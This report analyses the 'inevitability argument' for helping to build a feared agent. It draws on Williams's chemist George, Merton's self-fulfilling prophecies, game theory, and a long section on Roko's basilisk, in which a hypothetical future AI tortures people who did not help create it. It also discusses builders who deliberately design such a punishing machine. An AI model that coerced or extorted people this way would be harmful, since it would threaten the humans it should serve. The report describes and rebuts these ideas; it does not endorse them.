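# Helping to create a feared agent because one expects it anyway

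## The argument and the ideas needed to judge it

People sometimes help to create something they dread because they expect it to come whether or not they help. A civil servant who fears a would-be dictator may join his party early because his victory seems certain. A shareholder who distrusts a hostile bidder may sell to it because she expects the other shareholders to sell. The dictator and the bidder are examples of a *feared agent*, a person, organisation or machine that most of the people who could help create it or bring it to power would prefer not to have. The *inevitability argument* is the reasoning that one should help the feared agent because it is coming anyway. People who could contribute are *helpers* if they do and *refusers* if they don't. The feared agent arises only if enough people help, so the argument's prediction may come true because many people accept the argument.

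Joe Benton left the safety team at Anthropic, a leading AI company, in late August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that many of his colleagues there were terrified by the risks of the systems they were building. He reported that safety researchers at such companies feel they can either stop, in which case "other, less conscientious people take their place", or carry on and perhaps take part in enormous harm. His former manager, Evan Hubinger, still works at Anthropic. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher with similar fears, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives", as Welch (2026) reported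 in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*. Hubinger and Coxon both think the danger is serious, so that belief alone cannot explain why one stayed and the other left.

Philosophers have long had a simpler version of the argument. In Bernard Williams's *Against Utilitarianism*, a chemist named George opposes chemical warfare. His wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the laboratory will carry on and the job will go to a man without George's scruples, who is likely to push the research harder.

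### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the inevitability argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The feared agent will probably exist.
2. My refusal will not stop it.
3. Once it exists, helpers will fare better than refusers.
4. Helping is affordable.
5. So I should help.

Either of premises 1 and 2 can be true without the other, although they sound alike. An engineer who alone can finish a weapon, and who knows she will probably give in and finish it, can accept that the weapon will probably exist even though her refusal would stop it. A single voter may be unable to stop a would-be dictator who is unlikely to win anyway.

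The argument needs premise 2 to avoid a mistake described at the start of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass an exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. He overlooks that studying raises his chance of passing. Someone who thinks "if the agent comes I shall be glad I helped, and if it never comes I have lost little" makes the same mistake if her help raises the chance of its coming. The objection fails only if her help makes no difference to that chance, or too little to matter.

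Premise 3 assumes that the feared agent can tell helpers from refusers and has some reason to treat them differently. The most extreme version of this assumption is in Roko's basilisk, an internet thought experiment about a future machine that punishes people who foresaw it and did not help to build it. Premise 4 is vaguer than it looks. The downsides of helping include lost money, effort and a bad conscience, and a full account would also count any harm that the help makes more likely.

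Even if all four premises hold, the "should" in the conclusion is only advice about self-interest, because premises 3 and 4 concern what happens to the helper. George could accept that advice as sound and still think it wrong to work on chemical weapons.

### Three motives for helping

People who say "it is coming anyway" may have different reasons for helping. Some want to escape punishment. Others want part of the gains, such as a salary, company stock or a post under the new ruler. Others hope to make the feared agent less bad than a rival's version would be. One person can have all of these motives, but each depends on different facts.

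Helping to escape punishment makes sense only if the feared agent will exist and will hold past refusal against people. The gains from helping depend on much less. A person who helps for the money hardly needs premise 1, because an employer pays salaries before the feared agent exists, even if it never does. Helping in the hope of making the agent less bad doesn't require premise 3, since everybody would benefit, including those who refused. It does require that a worse version would otherwise arrive and that the helper has enough influence to improve on it.

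George has two of the motives. The job would ease his family's troubles, and taking it would keep out a more zealous man. Nobody threatens him. Benton's colleagues, as he describes them, worry mainly about who would replace them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, wrote openly about how the motives mix. Carlsmith (2025) explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that his new job was to help design the character of the company's AI model, Claude. This is the sort of work a person would choose to make a feared machine less bad. In the same post he said he would try to arrange his finances so that he could cope with leaving the company and with its shares losing value, but he recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader asked why, in that case, he felt comfortable taking the shares at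 all.

A fair way to separate the motives is to imagine that the help is anonymous. A secret helper escapes no punishment and collects no reward, because nobody knows whom to spare or pay, but she may still make the feared agent less bad. Another way is to imagine that the rival gives up. The helper could then no longer hope to improve on the rival's version, but she could still be paid or fear punishment. If she would go on helping anyway, she was not doing it only because of the rival.

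### How an expectation can make itself true

The idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy comes from the sociologist Robert Merton. His famous example, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton 1948), is an imaginary bank, the Last National, which is flourishing in 1932 and holds a large part of its resources in a form it can readily turn into cash. One Wednesday, far more customers than usual arrive because they have heard a rumour that the bank is insolvent. The rumour is false, but no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. As the queue lengthens, each remaining depositor has more reason to withdraw her money before it runs out, and within two days the bank has failed.

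Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief, false when people first hold it, that leads them to behave in a way that makes it true. He thought such prophecies occurred only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. In another of his examples, two nations come to believe that war between them is "inevitable", each arms itself in response to the other, and the expectation of war helps to cause it. Those who predicted the war then cite it as proof that they had been right.

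The later *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) describes the bank run step by step. One depositor believes that the bank is insolvent and withdraws. That withdrawal leads a second depositor to believe it and withdraw, which persuades a third, until the withdrawals together make the bank fail. Biggs changes Merton's definition in two ways. The belief may be arbitrary rather than false, because in some cases there was no fact at the start for anyone to get wrong. And at least some of the people involved must mistake their belief for a response to the facts when it was a cause of them.

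In the inevitability argument, a self-fulfilling prophecy affects premise 1, that the feared agent will probably exist, but does not undermine premise 2. A depositor who leaves her savings in the Last National is right to think that this will not save the bank. Every depositor can therefore be correct that the bank will fail and that she cannot prevent it, even though it fails only because they all act on these beliefs. The fact that the prophecy is self-fulfilling does not show that any depositor has miscalculated.

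Not every confident prediction of a feared agent is a self-fulfilling prophecy. Some banks fail because they really are insolvent, and Biggs stressed that the people involved find it very hard to tell these failures from self-fulfilling ones. His test is to ask what would have happened if people had believed something else. Suppose George and every chemist with similar scruples came to think that the laboratory could not survive without them. The zealous rival would still want the job, so the research might go on. If it did, premise 1 was never a self-fulfilling prophecy. But if the laboratory could hire only reluctant chemists, each there because he expected the others to come, a change in their beliefs could close it. The same test applies to the "less conscientious people" in Benton's account. The inevitability argument does not address the factual question of whether they want to build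 the machine or have merely given up on stopping it.

Understanding the mechanism is not always enough to escape it. British drivers know that they keep left only because everyone else does, and they still keep left. Biggs gives this as an example of something that is *not* a self-fulfilling prophecy, but a helper who understands why the feared agent is coming may likewise still face a world in which most others are helping. Merton put little faith in telling people the truth and looked to changes in institutions. He noted that an average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year in the four years around the crash of 1929. In the twelve years after the government began to insure deposits and passed other banking laws, the average was 28. Because his figures cover suspensions of every kind and several reforms at once, we cannot tell from them how many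 runs on sound banks the insurance itself prevented. They do fit his explanation, since insured depositors have no reason to rush to withdraw their money before others do.

A prediction can also change people's behaviour so that the predicted event does not happen. Merton mentioned this "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. A public warning about a feared agent could help bring the agent about or help prevent it, depending on whether those who hear the warning rush to join in creating it or organise to refuse.

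### Two games

How much other people's behaviour should influence a possible helper depends on how their choices affect her result. Game theory studies such situations, and this report uses two of its terms throughout. A choice is *dominant* if it gives a player a better result than the alternatives whatever the other players do. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, in which nobody gains by changing only their own.

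The *prisoner's dilemma* takes its name from a story about two accomplices in separate cells. A prosecutor offers both the same terms. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both receive token sentences on a lesser charge. Game theorists call silence "cooperating" (with the other prisoner) and confession "defecting". In the table below, higher numbers are better, and the first number in each pair is Player A's payoff.

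| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 4 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 3 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore dominant for A, and likewise for B. The game's only equilibrium is mutual defection, where each gets 3, although both would prefer the 4 they would each get if both cooperated.

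The *stag hunt* goes back to a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. Here cooperating means hunting the stag, and the payoffs are those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997):

| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

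This table differs from the first only in the payoff for defecting against someone who cooperates, which has dropped from 5 to 3, so neither choice is dominant any more. Each hunter does best by hunting whatever his partner hunts. The game has two equilibria, and both hunters prefer the one with the stag, but a hunter who doubts that his partner will go for the stag may sensibly settle for the hare. In the version for many players that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a player does better by cooperating when most others cooperate and by defecting when most others defect.

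Here, "cooperating" means joining the other possible helpers in refusing to help the feared agent, and "defecting" means helping it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by helping even if she is certain that everyone else will refuse, so her expectations make no difference and her choice doesn't depend on a self-fulfilling prophecy. In a stag hunt, she would rather refuse as long as enough others do, so what people expect of each other can determine which equilibrium they reach. Merton's depositors are in something close to a stag hunt, since each is content to leave her money in the bank if the rest leave theirs.

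### Choices that tend to match

So far each player has treated the other's choice as unconnected with her own. Suppose instead that the two prisoners are psychological twins and know that they think alike. Their choices are then *correlated*, meaning that they tend to match although neither causes the other. Causal decision theory ranks options by what they would bring about. A's silence does nothing to keep B silent, and A does better by confessing whatever B does, so a causal theorist confesses. Evidential decision theory ranks options by how things are likely to turn out given that one has chosen them, so it takes the correlation into account. If the twins match 90 percent of the time, cooperating in the first table is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6 on average, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.2, so an evidential theorist stays silent. The causal theorist replies that silence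 here is, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's phrase, "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good result but does nothing to produce it. Philosophers remain divided. In the inevitability argument, the dispute centres on premise 2, because a person whose refusal stops nothing by itself may still regard it as evidence that many people like her are refusing too.

### The questions in order

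Someone weighing an inevitability argument can take it apart in this order:

1. Why would the feared agent punish those who refused, once it exists and their refusal is in the past?
2. How much does one person's help change the chance that it arrives?
3. Are the possible helpers in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or some other game?
4. How much distrust of the others makes helping the better choice?
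5. Can the feared party make offers now, before it has the power it is seeking?
6. What follows if the others reason in the same way?
7. How well does the argument stand up when AI developers use it?
8. What could change the things people expect of each other?

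## Ask why the feared agent would punish those who refused

According to premise 3 of the inevitability argument, helpers will fare better than refusers once the feared agent exists. By then, no punishment can undo the refusals. A new dictator may still punish people who stayed out of his party, to frighten those who might resist him next year. That reason disappears if punishment can no longer influence anyone's behaviour. Roko's basilisk is the best-known attempt to show that an agent could have reason to punish past refusals even then.

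### Roko's post

In July 2010 a user called Roko published the argument on LessWrong, a community blog founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had proposed giving a very powerful AI the goal of doing what humanity would want on fuller reflection, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. Roko asked how such an AI would treat people who could have brought it about sooner. In a passage quoted on LessWrong's wiki, he suggested that it might have committed itself to punishing potential donors who knew about threats to humanity's survival but gave less than "100% of their disposable incomes" to reducing them. Fear of the punishment would raise donations, which would make a good outcome more likely. Roko thought the AI would single out people who had considered the argument, because they were the most likely to be able to simulate its reasoning. The argument is known as Roko's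 basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing it would supposedly put a person in danger.

Roko concluded that nobody should ever build an AI of this kind, as Rob Bensinger stressed in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015). When a commenter objected that threats of torture would produce a mob with pitchforks rather than more donations, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. He wanted to replace the AI's proposed goal with one that left it unable to threaten people who were working to reduce the risks. Later retellings in the press reversed his argument, presenting it as a reason to obey. His AI was also an unusual feared agent, because many of his readers would have welcomed it if not for the threat.

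Roko mentioned that the idea had given one person at Yudkowsky's research institute terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky answered with an angry comment, deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the topic from LessWrong for several years. He later wrote on Reddit that yelling at Roko had been foolish, and that he had never thought the scenario might be right. He had feared that somebody might find a variant that worked, and he saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it. The ban backfired because outsiders took it as proof that the site's users believed the argument, while the users, most of whom had rejected it, could not explain themselves there. The ban had ended by the time Bensinger wrote.

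### How a threat could reach backwards

Roko took his mechanism from work on prisoner's dilemmas between agents who reason alike, such as the psychological twins. Yudkowsky had proposed timeless decision theory as an alternative to causal decision theory. Two agents can cooperate in the dilemma if both use this theory and both know this. The cryptographer Wei Dai then developed updateless decision theory, which chooses a whole policy rather than one act at a time. An agent using either theory takes into account that an accurate prediction of its choice will match whatever it chooses. Writers call this influence *acausal* because it is supposed to run through one agent's prediction of another, with no physical cause between them.

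LessWrong's wiki page explains Roko's use of the idea with two agents. Alice lives first, and Bob will exist only later.

1. Alice is certain that Bob will exist, and she knows his source code exactly.
2. The code makes Bob do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't.
3. Alice therefore knows what will follow from each choice, and she leaves the money.

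Bob has been paid without sending a message. Step 2 is the difficult one, because the code must ensure that Bob really would punish Alice if she didn't pay. If Bob reasons causally, he won't punish her. By the time he exists, she has already paid or failed to pay, and punishing her would use up resources without changing that. Alice can see this in the code, so she keeps her money.

A Bob who uses timeless or updateless decision theory reasons differently. Alice read his code accurately, so she in effect had a copy of it in her head, and that copy showed her whatever he decides now. If he is the kind of agent that spares refusers, Alice knew it and left him nothing.

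As an invented example, suppose the money is worth 100 to Bob and punishing Alice would leave him worse off by 5. The table shows Bob's result.

| | Alice reads the code correctly and pays only if Bob would punish | Alice cannot read the code but pays anyway | Alice refuses whatever the code contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob would punish a refuser** | 100 | 100 | −5 |
| **Bob would spare a refuser** | 0 | 100 | 0 |

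Being ready to punish helps Bob only in the first column. It makes no difference in the second and leaves him 5 worse off in the third. Roko's argument therefore works only if living people are like Alice in the first column.

### Why the threat fails

Yudkowsky set out several objections in a Reddit discussion in 2014. The most obvious is that a future agent has no incentive to follow through on the threat, because punishing people for past actions uses resources and gains it nothing. This objection is decisive against an agent that reasons causally. Yudkowsky admitted that it is weaker against other agents, since the decision theories that let twins cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma also cast doubt on it. Nobody knows which decision theory a future AI would follow, so this objection alone cannot settle the matter.

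His next objection applies whichever theory the AI follows. An AI that could influence people through fear would do best if they believed in the punishment and it never had to spend resources carrying it out. A bluff would serve it just as well, as in the table's second column. Bluffing would fail only if people could tell an AI that will punish from one that merely seems likely to. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get themselves blackmailed in this way even if they tried. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, made the same point in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), arguing that making a conditional deal with a particular AI would require simulating it in great detail, which someone vaguely imagining a future AI does not do.

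A person who worries about the basilisk got the idea from Roko's post or from somebody's account of it, and she would have the same idea whether or not any machine later punished anyone. What the machine eventually does cannot affect her choice, so it cannot win her help by really punishing people. One commenter on Raemon's post asked why an AI would not torture people anyway, if doing so made cooperation even slightly more likely. Torture would make cooperation more likely only if some people's decisions depended on what the AI was really going to do, and people cannot make their decisions depend on something they cannot detect.

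People who ignore threats make them unprofitable, so they also belong in the third column. LessWrong's wiki page recommends a credible commitment never to give in to blackmail, because blackmailers will then have less reason to try. Yudkowsky has illustrated the principle with a game in which two people must agree on how to divide some money or get nothing. He considers $5 a fair share for the other player. If she demands $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below five in six, so on average she gets slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5, the amount she could have had by asking for a fair share. Nobody owes a torturer a share, so under the same rule people would always refuse the basilisk.

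This reply has a gap, as the wiki page acknowledges, because nobody has formally worked out a decision theory that keeps the benefits of cooperation and is provably safe from blackmail. Nobody has shown that timeless or updateless agents would give in to blackmail, either.

In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a 2014 LessWrong discussion of a web comic that mentioned the basilisk, a user called Jiro raised this gap. Jiro imagined an AI that commits to punishing even those who would never yield. It would lose a little with each punishment, but it might gain overall if its known willingness to punish made others submit. Jiro doubted that most humans could commit to refusing in the same way. Another user, bogus, replied that it makes little sense to speak of one side committing first when the two merely predict each other. The commitment also helps the AI only if some people can detect it and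 submit because of it, so Jiro's AI still needs people in the first column. Nor does refusing take unusual strength of will, since, as Jiro observed, someone who can't or won't follow the argument to its conclusion never gives in to it.

### The case that the replies are inconclusive

In April 2026 a LessWrong user called Horosphere published *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans*. Horosphere complained that the site's users agree that the threat fails but disagree about why, and that none of their reasons is conclusive. Horosphere dropped Roko's assumption that the AI is benevolent and supposed only that it has some goal it can achieve better by existing. On this view a person needs to follow only the short piece of reasoning that leads the AI to punish, which is simple enough for a human, and does not have to model a superintelligent mind in detail. The resources needed to punish people need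 not deter the AI either, since it could carry out the threat in a small share of cases. Horosphere concluded that someone who had already thought hard about the basilisk would do better to comply, because even a 0.1 percent chance of sufficiently terrible torture outweighs everything else.

Horosphere is right that there is no proof. Some of the underlying theory is unsettled, and it may matter for dealings between AIs that can inspect each other's code. One commenter on Raemon's post thought that acausal extortion of humans by AIs probably doesn't work, but still worried about what would happen once AIs existed. But a person deciding whether to comply needs a reason to think that complying would make her safer, and the lack of proof that it wouldn't is not such a reason.

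A person can understand the post's short argument for punishing refusers without knowing that an AI will act on it. The AI could follow the same reasoning, notice that people would have feared it just as much if it had meant to spare them, and decide not to punish anyone. Horosphere saw this problem and wrote that if the AI could logically discard the reasoning, the human must have been mistaken to think it sound. But the reasoning is sound only if people respond to what the AI will really do, and understanding the reasoning doesn't give anyone that ability.

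Horosphere also pointed to the many people who remain frightened after hearing the counterarguments, and took their fear as a sign that the threat has some influence on people. Perhaps some of them would act on that fear. They would then be in the second column, complying because of a rumour, and a later machine would gain nothing by making the rumour true.

However terrible the torture would be, fear of it is a reason to comply only if complying makes the torture less likely, and we have little basis for thinking that it would.

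### Many gods, many machines

The mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a rational person should try to believe in God, because a believer gives up little and an unbeliever risks an infinite loss. The anthropologist Beth Singler compared his wager with the basilisk in *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* (2018), and treated the basilisk as a case of implicit religion, a commitment that takes a religious form. A standard reply to Pascal is that there are many possible gods, some of whom might punish the belief he recommends.

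In the xkcd discussion, a user called AmagicalFishy replied to Roko by asking why we shouldn't imagine an AI so advanced that it gives eternal bliss to everybody who did *not* help to create the basilisk. RowanE answered that we know something about future AIs, because humans will have built them if they exist. On this view, we need not assume that for every AI with one demand there is an equally likely AI with the opposite demand. Horosphere similarly argued that an AI is more likely to want to exist than not to.

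These answers are not enough, because the objection does not require the opposite demands to cancel out exactly. Helping makes sense only if the chance of punishment for refusing is greater than the chance of punishment for helping, and by enough to justify what the helper gives up. Suppose two rival AIs might be built, and helping one makes the other less likely. If both are the punishing kind, each has as much reason to punish its rival's helpers as to punish people who did nothing. A frightened person cannot work out which one to help just from knowing that both want to exist.

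Even the two versions of the basilisk described here make conflicting demands, so someone who obeyed one might well count as refusing the other. Roko's AI wanted people to give everything they could spare to reducing the dangers to humanity, whereas Horosphere thought complying meant speeding up AI progress.

Raemon's post draws on the work of Andrew Critch, who expects that if advanced civilisations can deal with each other acausally at all, they will form something like a society with shared norms. If he is right, it is a mistake to dwell on a bargain with one particular blackmailer. Horosphere suspected that such norms might protect only minds far more capable than ours. That may be true, but we would then know even less about what these agents wanted from us, and we could not comply without knowing what they wanted.

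The acausal threat therefore gives nobody a reason to help build anything, not even someone who has read every argument about it and worried for months. Worrying does not let her read a future machine's decisions, and a machine would gain nothing by hurting her for it. She only has to avoid acting on the threat, even if she has no perfect refutation and had not resolved to refuse before she first heard of the idea.

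Raemon wrote a post for readers in this position. About once a month, a new user comes to LessWrong distressed by the basilisk or something like it. Explanations seldom satisfy these users for long, because they soon think of a special case that nobody has addressed. Raemon suspects that by this stage they usually keep asking because of anxiety, but does not know what works best. Raemon suggests things such as sleep, exercise, time with friends and finding something else to think about, and recommends that people who cannot put the thoughts aside see a therapist, or a psychiatrist who can check for depression or anxiety. Raemon also reports knowing roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and are not worried about extortion.

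### Builders who design the punishment themselves

The xkcd discussion also contains a version of the argument that requires nothing acausal. One user had suggested replacing the torture in the story with a reward. FiftyTwo asked what incentive the AI would have to reward people who had already helped. TobyBartels gave the acausal answer that people will help if they have good reason to expect the reward, and they can have good reason only if the AI really does give it.

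Another user, DanArmak, did not see why anything acausal was involved. If he buys shares in a company that builds an AI, and the AI then makes money for the company's owners, he is repaid for his earlier contribution through ordinary cause and effect. JoshuaFox replied that shareholders can count on being paid because the legal system enforces their rights. An AI that does not exist yet cannot bind itself to repay anyone, and once it exists, the help has already been given.

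DanArmak answered that the builders can design the agent to punish those who refused. They decide what it does, as with any other tool, so people who want a reward can build a machine that rewards its builders. Similarly, someone who works on the basilisk knows that it will punish those who don't, "because that's how you're building it". She builds it because she fears that otherwise someone else will, and that it will then punish her.

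Most objections to Roko's argument have little force against this one. The machine needs no reason of its own to punish, because its builders have made punishing refusers one of its goals. A possible helper has to find out what certain people are building and whether they are likely to succeed, which is difficult but familiar work, unlike predicting a superintelligence. The many-gods objection is also weaker, since a real project with a known design makes one particular demand much more likely than its opposites.

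Ignoring threats also protects Alice less well if other people have already designed the machine to punish refusers. A blackmailer has no motive to threaten her if she never gives in, but her refusal does not change the machine's design. The user wedrifid told Jiro in the same discussion that refusing to be blackmailed is not enough when other humans can build the torturing AI anyway.

Human institutions can work in the same way. Suppose a would-be dictator's party has a rule that, after it takes power, the good posts will go to people who joined beforehand. Once the party has won, the leader may see no further use for the rule, but the early members will want to keep it because it keeps latecomers out of their jobs. The leader may also want to be known for keeping his word, since he will need supporters again. Vaniver, another participant in the discussion, noted that a living person may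 decide to punish for the sake of their reputation even when the punishment can't affect what has already happened. A party can also announce its terms while it is still weak, unlike a machine that nobody has built yet.

The *treatment gap* is how much worse the feared agent would treat someone who refused to help create it than someone who helped. Roko tried to derive this gap from how a future mind would reason. In DanArmak's version, people deliberately create the gap in advance, so premise 3 can be true for ordinary reasons.

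DanArmak wrote that building first makes sense if one has a valid reason to fear that someone else will build the machine and if one can't prevent it by other means. He added that he had no strong reason to think anyone would. His version also requires the builders to have chosen a machine that punishes, since someone who only wanted to be safe could try to finish first with a machine that punished nobody.

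Suppose a hundred engineers dread the machine, and each would work on it only because she fears the others will finish it without her. They are in much the same position as Merton's depositors. They will build the machine if they expect one another to, and otherwise it will never exist to punish anyone.

An engineer in this position can look for evidence about the others, which Roko's readers could not do with their imagined AI. She can ask who has joined, how much money the project has, and whether its members want the machine or are as frightened as she is. Talking with them may change her mind or theirs.

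## Work out what one person's help changes

Suppose one of the engineers learns that the machine's designers intend it to punish refusers and will probably finish it. She has good evidence for premises 1 and 3 of the inevitability argument, but she still needs evidence for premise 2, that her refusal will not stop the machine. Premise 2 matters even if she cares only about herself, because helping spares her the punishment but not whatever the machine does to everybody. If her help makes the machine more likely, she has to weigh that extra risk against the punishment she avoids.

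### The condition for helping

The comparison needs five quantities, with all losses in the same units:

- p₀ is the chance that the feared agent arises if she refuses.
- p₁ is the chance that it arises if she helps.
- c is the cost of helping, including money, effort and a bad conscience.
- H is the *shared harm*, the loss that each person bears if the feared agent exists, whether or not that person helped.
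- g is the treatment gap, which here is the extra loss that the agent inflicts on a refuser.

An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If she refuses, she loses H + g with probability p₀, so her expected loss is p₀ × (H + g). If she helps, she loses c for certain and H with probability p₁, which comes to c + p₁ × H. Helping is better when the second figure is smaller than the first. Subtracting p₀ × H from both gives the condition for helping:

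**p₀ × g > c + (p₁ − p₀) × H**

The left side is the punishment she can expect to avoid. The right side is what she gives up by helping plus the shared harm her help adds on average. If part of the gap is a reward for helpers, H on the right should be the harm minus that reward.

The blog post *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* (2025) gives a simpler condition, p(R + P) > c, where p is the probability that the basilisk comes into existence, R is the reward for helping and P is the punishment for refusing. R + P is the treatment gap, g, so the condition is p × g > c, which compares only the threat with the cost. The post uses the same p for helpers and refusers. This assumes that p₁ equals p₀, so the shared harm drops out however large it is.

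The post ends by saying that the argument requires people to be remarkably selfish, since it leaves out the enormous harm to others. But using a single p also leaves out the helper's own share of the harm. If her help made no difference, caring about others would not change the result, because they would suffer the same harm whatever she did. The post also describes the basilisk as a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, which believers make more likely by helping. If their combined help raises the probability, then at least one believer's help must raise it when we add their contributions one at a time.

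### A worked example

The invented values p₀ = 0.6, g = 50, c = 5 and H = 1,000 describe a feared agent that does far more harm by existing than by punishing any one refuser. The simple condition strongly favours helping, because 0.6 × 50 = 30, which is six times c. The full condition is 30 > 5 + (p₁ − p₀) × 1,000, so helping is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of the agent's arrival by less than 0.025.

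| Rise in the chance if she helps (p₁ − p₀) | Expected loss if she refuses | Expected loss if she helps | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 630 | 605 | Help |
| 0.01 | 630 | 615 | Help |
| 0.025 | 630 | 630 | Neither |
| 0.05 | 630 | 655 | Refuse |

An engineer whose work would raise the chance of the machine existing from 60 to 65 percent should therefore refuse out of pure self-interest, even though she believes it will probably exist and punish her.

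Her help can raise the chance that the agent arrives by at most 0.4, from 0.6 to 1. With a harsher punishment, where g exceeds 675, she does better by helping even if her help makes the agent certain to arrive, since 0.6 × 675 − 5 = 400. Stories such as Roko's basilisk depend on extreme torture partly for this reason. With a milder threat, a person has to find out how much her help would raise the chance.

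So far H has included only her own loss. If she cares about other people, H should also include their losses, weighted by how much they matter to her. Suppose the agent would cause each of a million other people a loss of 1,000, and she gives their losses the same weight as her own. H is then about a billion, and helping is worthwhile only if it raises the chance by less than one in 40 million. If she gives each of their losses a thousandth of the weight of her own, the limit is about one in 40,000. The more she cares about others, the smaller the effect of her help must be for helping to be worthwhile.

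Helping can also make the agent less harmful, just as George might reduce the harm from chemical weapons research by taking a job that would otherwise go to a more zealous man. The last term of the condition then becomes p₁ times the harm if she helps, minus p₀ times the harm if she refuses. If her help raises the chance from 0.6 to 0.61, it must also make the agent about 1.6 percent less harmful to keep the expected harm the same.

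### What "it makes no difference" can mean

People usually express premise 2 by saying that it makes no difference whether they help. The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, examined this excuse as weapons scientists and arms exporters use it. A person who offers it may mean that her help has no effect, a small effect, or only a small chance of deciding the outcome. The condition leaves out the shared harm only if her help has no effect at all.

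That can happen if someone equally capable is certain to take her place, but usually a replacement is only likely. Suppose an engineer's work would raise the chance that the machine is built by 0.1 if her post otherwise stayed empty. If there is a 90 percent chance that an equally good engineer would fill it, her help raises the chance by only 0.01 on average, and in the worked example she should help. If the chance of a replacement is 70 percent, the rise is 0.03 and she should refuse. The break-even point is 75 percent, so it isn't enough that someone else would probably do the work. It also matters where the replacement would come from. If the project would have to move him from another post that it then couldn't fill, her refusal would still leave it one engineer short.

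People can easily mistake a small effect for no effect. Glover pointed out that people despair of doing anything about a famine because it will continue whatever they do, although saving one person matters as much in a famine as at any other time. Similarly, a rise in probability from 60 to 61 percent looks trivial beside the existing 60 percent. In the worked example, that rise adds 10 to the engineer's expected loss, twice what she gives up to help.

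Some effects are too small for anybody to notice. In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. A week later they return with moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl, which holds a hundred. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, yet the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that if a hundred acts like mine add up to a noticeable harm, I have caused a hundredth of it. He called this the principle of divisibility. People who each give a feared agent a little money or information, and so make it slightly more powerful, are in the bandits' position.

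Elections work differently, because a candidate either wins or loses. One vote changes the result only if it makes or breaks a tie. Similarly, if the feared agent arises once a fixed number of people have helped, one person's help matters only when the others fall exactly one short of that number. The probability of this is p₁ − p₀. The helper will probably change nothing, but if she changes anything, she brings about the whole harm. Glover noted that a voter who knew how everyone else would vote could tell whether her vote mattered. A possible helper rarely knows what all the others will do, so she has to work with the probability.

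Derek Parfit (1984) argued in *Reasons and Persons* that it is a mistake to ignore a small chance when the stakes are high or when many people run the same risk. If nuclear engineers ignored every one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure, a catastrophe would soon happen, because there are many reactors and each has many parts. Likewise, a possible helper who cares about others has to take into account the small chance that her help will be decisive.

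### Whether being replaceable excuses a person

Williams published the case of George in 1973 to show what utilitarians, who judge an act by its effect on everyone's welfare, must conclude when a replacement really is certain. They have to tell George to take the job, since the research will go ahead anyway and his family needs the money. Williams objected that this leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. If George refused, a utilitarian would hold him responsible for the zealous man's weapons. *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of course notes from Pomona College, calls this doctrine negative responsibility. The notes list as Williams's second complaint that a person who thinks like a utilitarian cannot keep his integrity.

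Glover defended the view that only consequences matter. According to another set of notes from the same course, Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), he accepted that an act that truly makes no difference is not wrong. He thought such acts were rarer than people claim, because people who use this excuse overlook side effects. A scientist who turns down weapons research can look for more useful work, which her replacement might never have done. If she refuses on principle, she may slightly change what her colleagues think of such research, and she can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite.

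Glover was also wary of the scientist who takes the job to do it slowly. She would have to deceive her employers for years, and he doubted that she could keep the deceit out of the rest of her life. *George the Chemist* (Talanker 2021) treats George's dilemma as one about sabotage and whether it can justify duplicity. In the condition for helping, a successful saboteur makes p₁ lower than p₀, so her help reduces the expected harm. But she has to do enough real work to keep her job, and she may misjudge how much that work contributes.

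Williams thought side effects were usually uncertain, and he suspected that philosophers sometimes brought them in just to reach the respectable answer. George would feel guilty working in the laboratory, but a utilitarian who thinks he ought to be there must regard this guilt as irrational and cannot give it much weight. George's example also wouldn't influence many people, since he is not a public figure and other chemists have probably made up their minds already.

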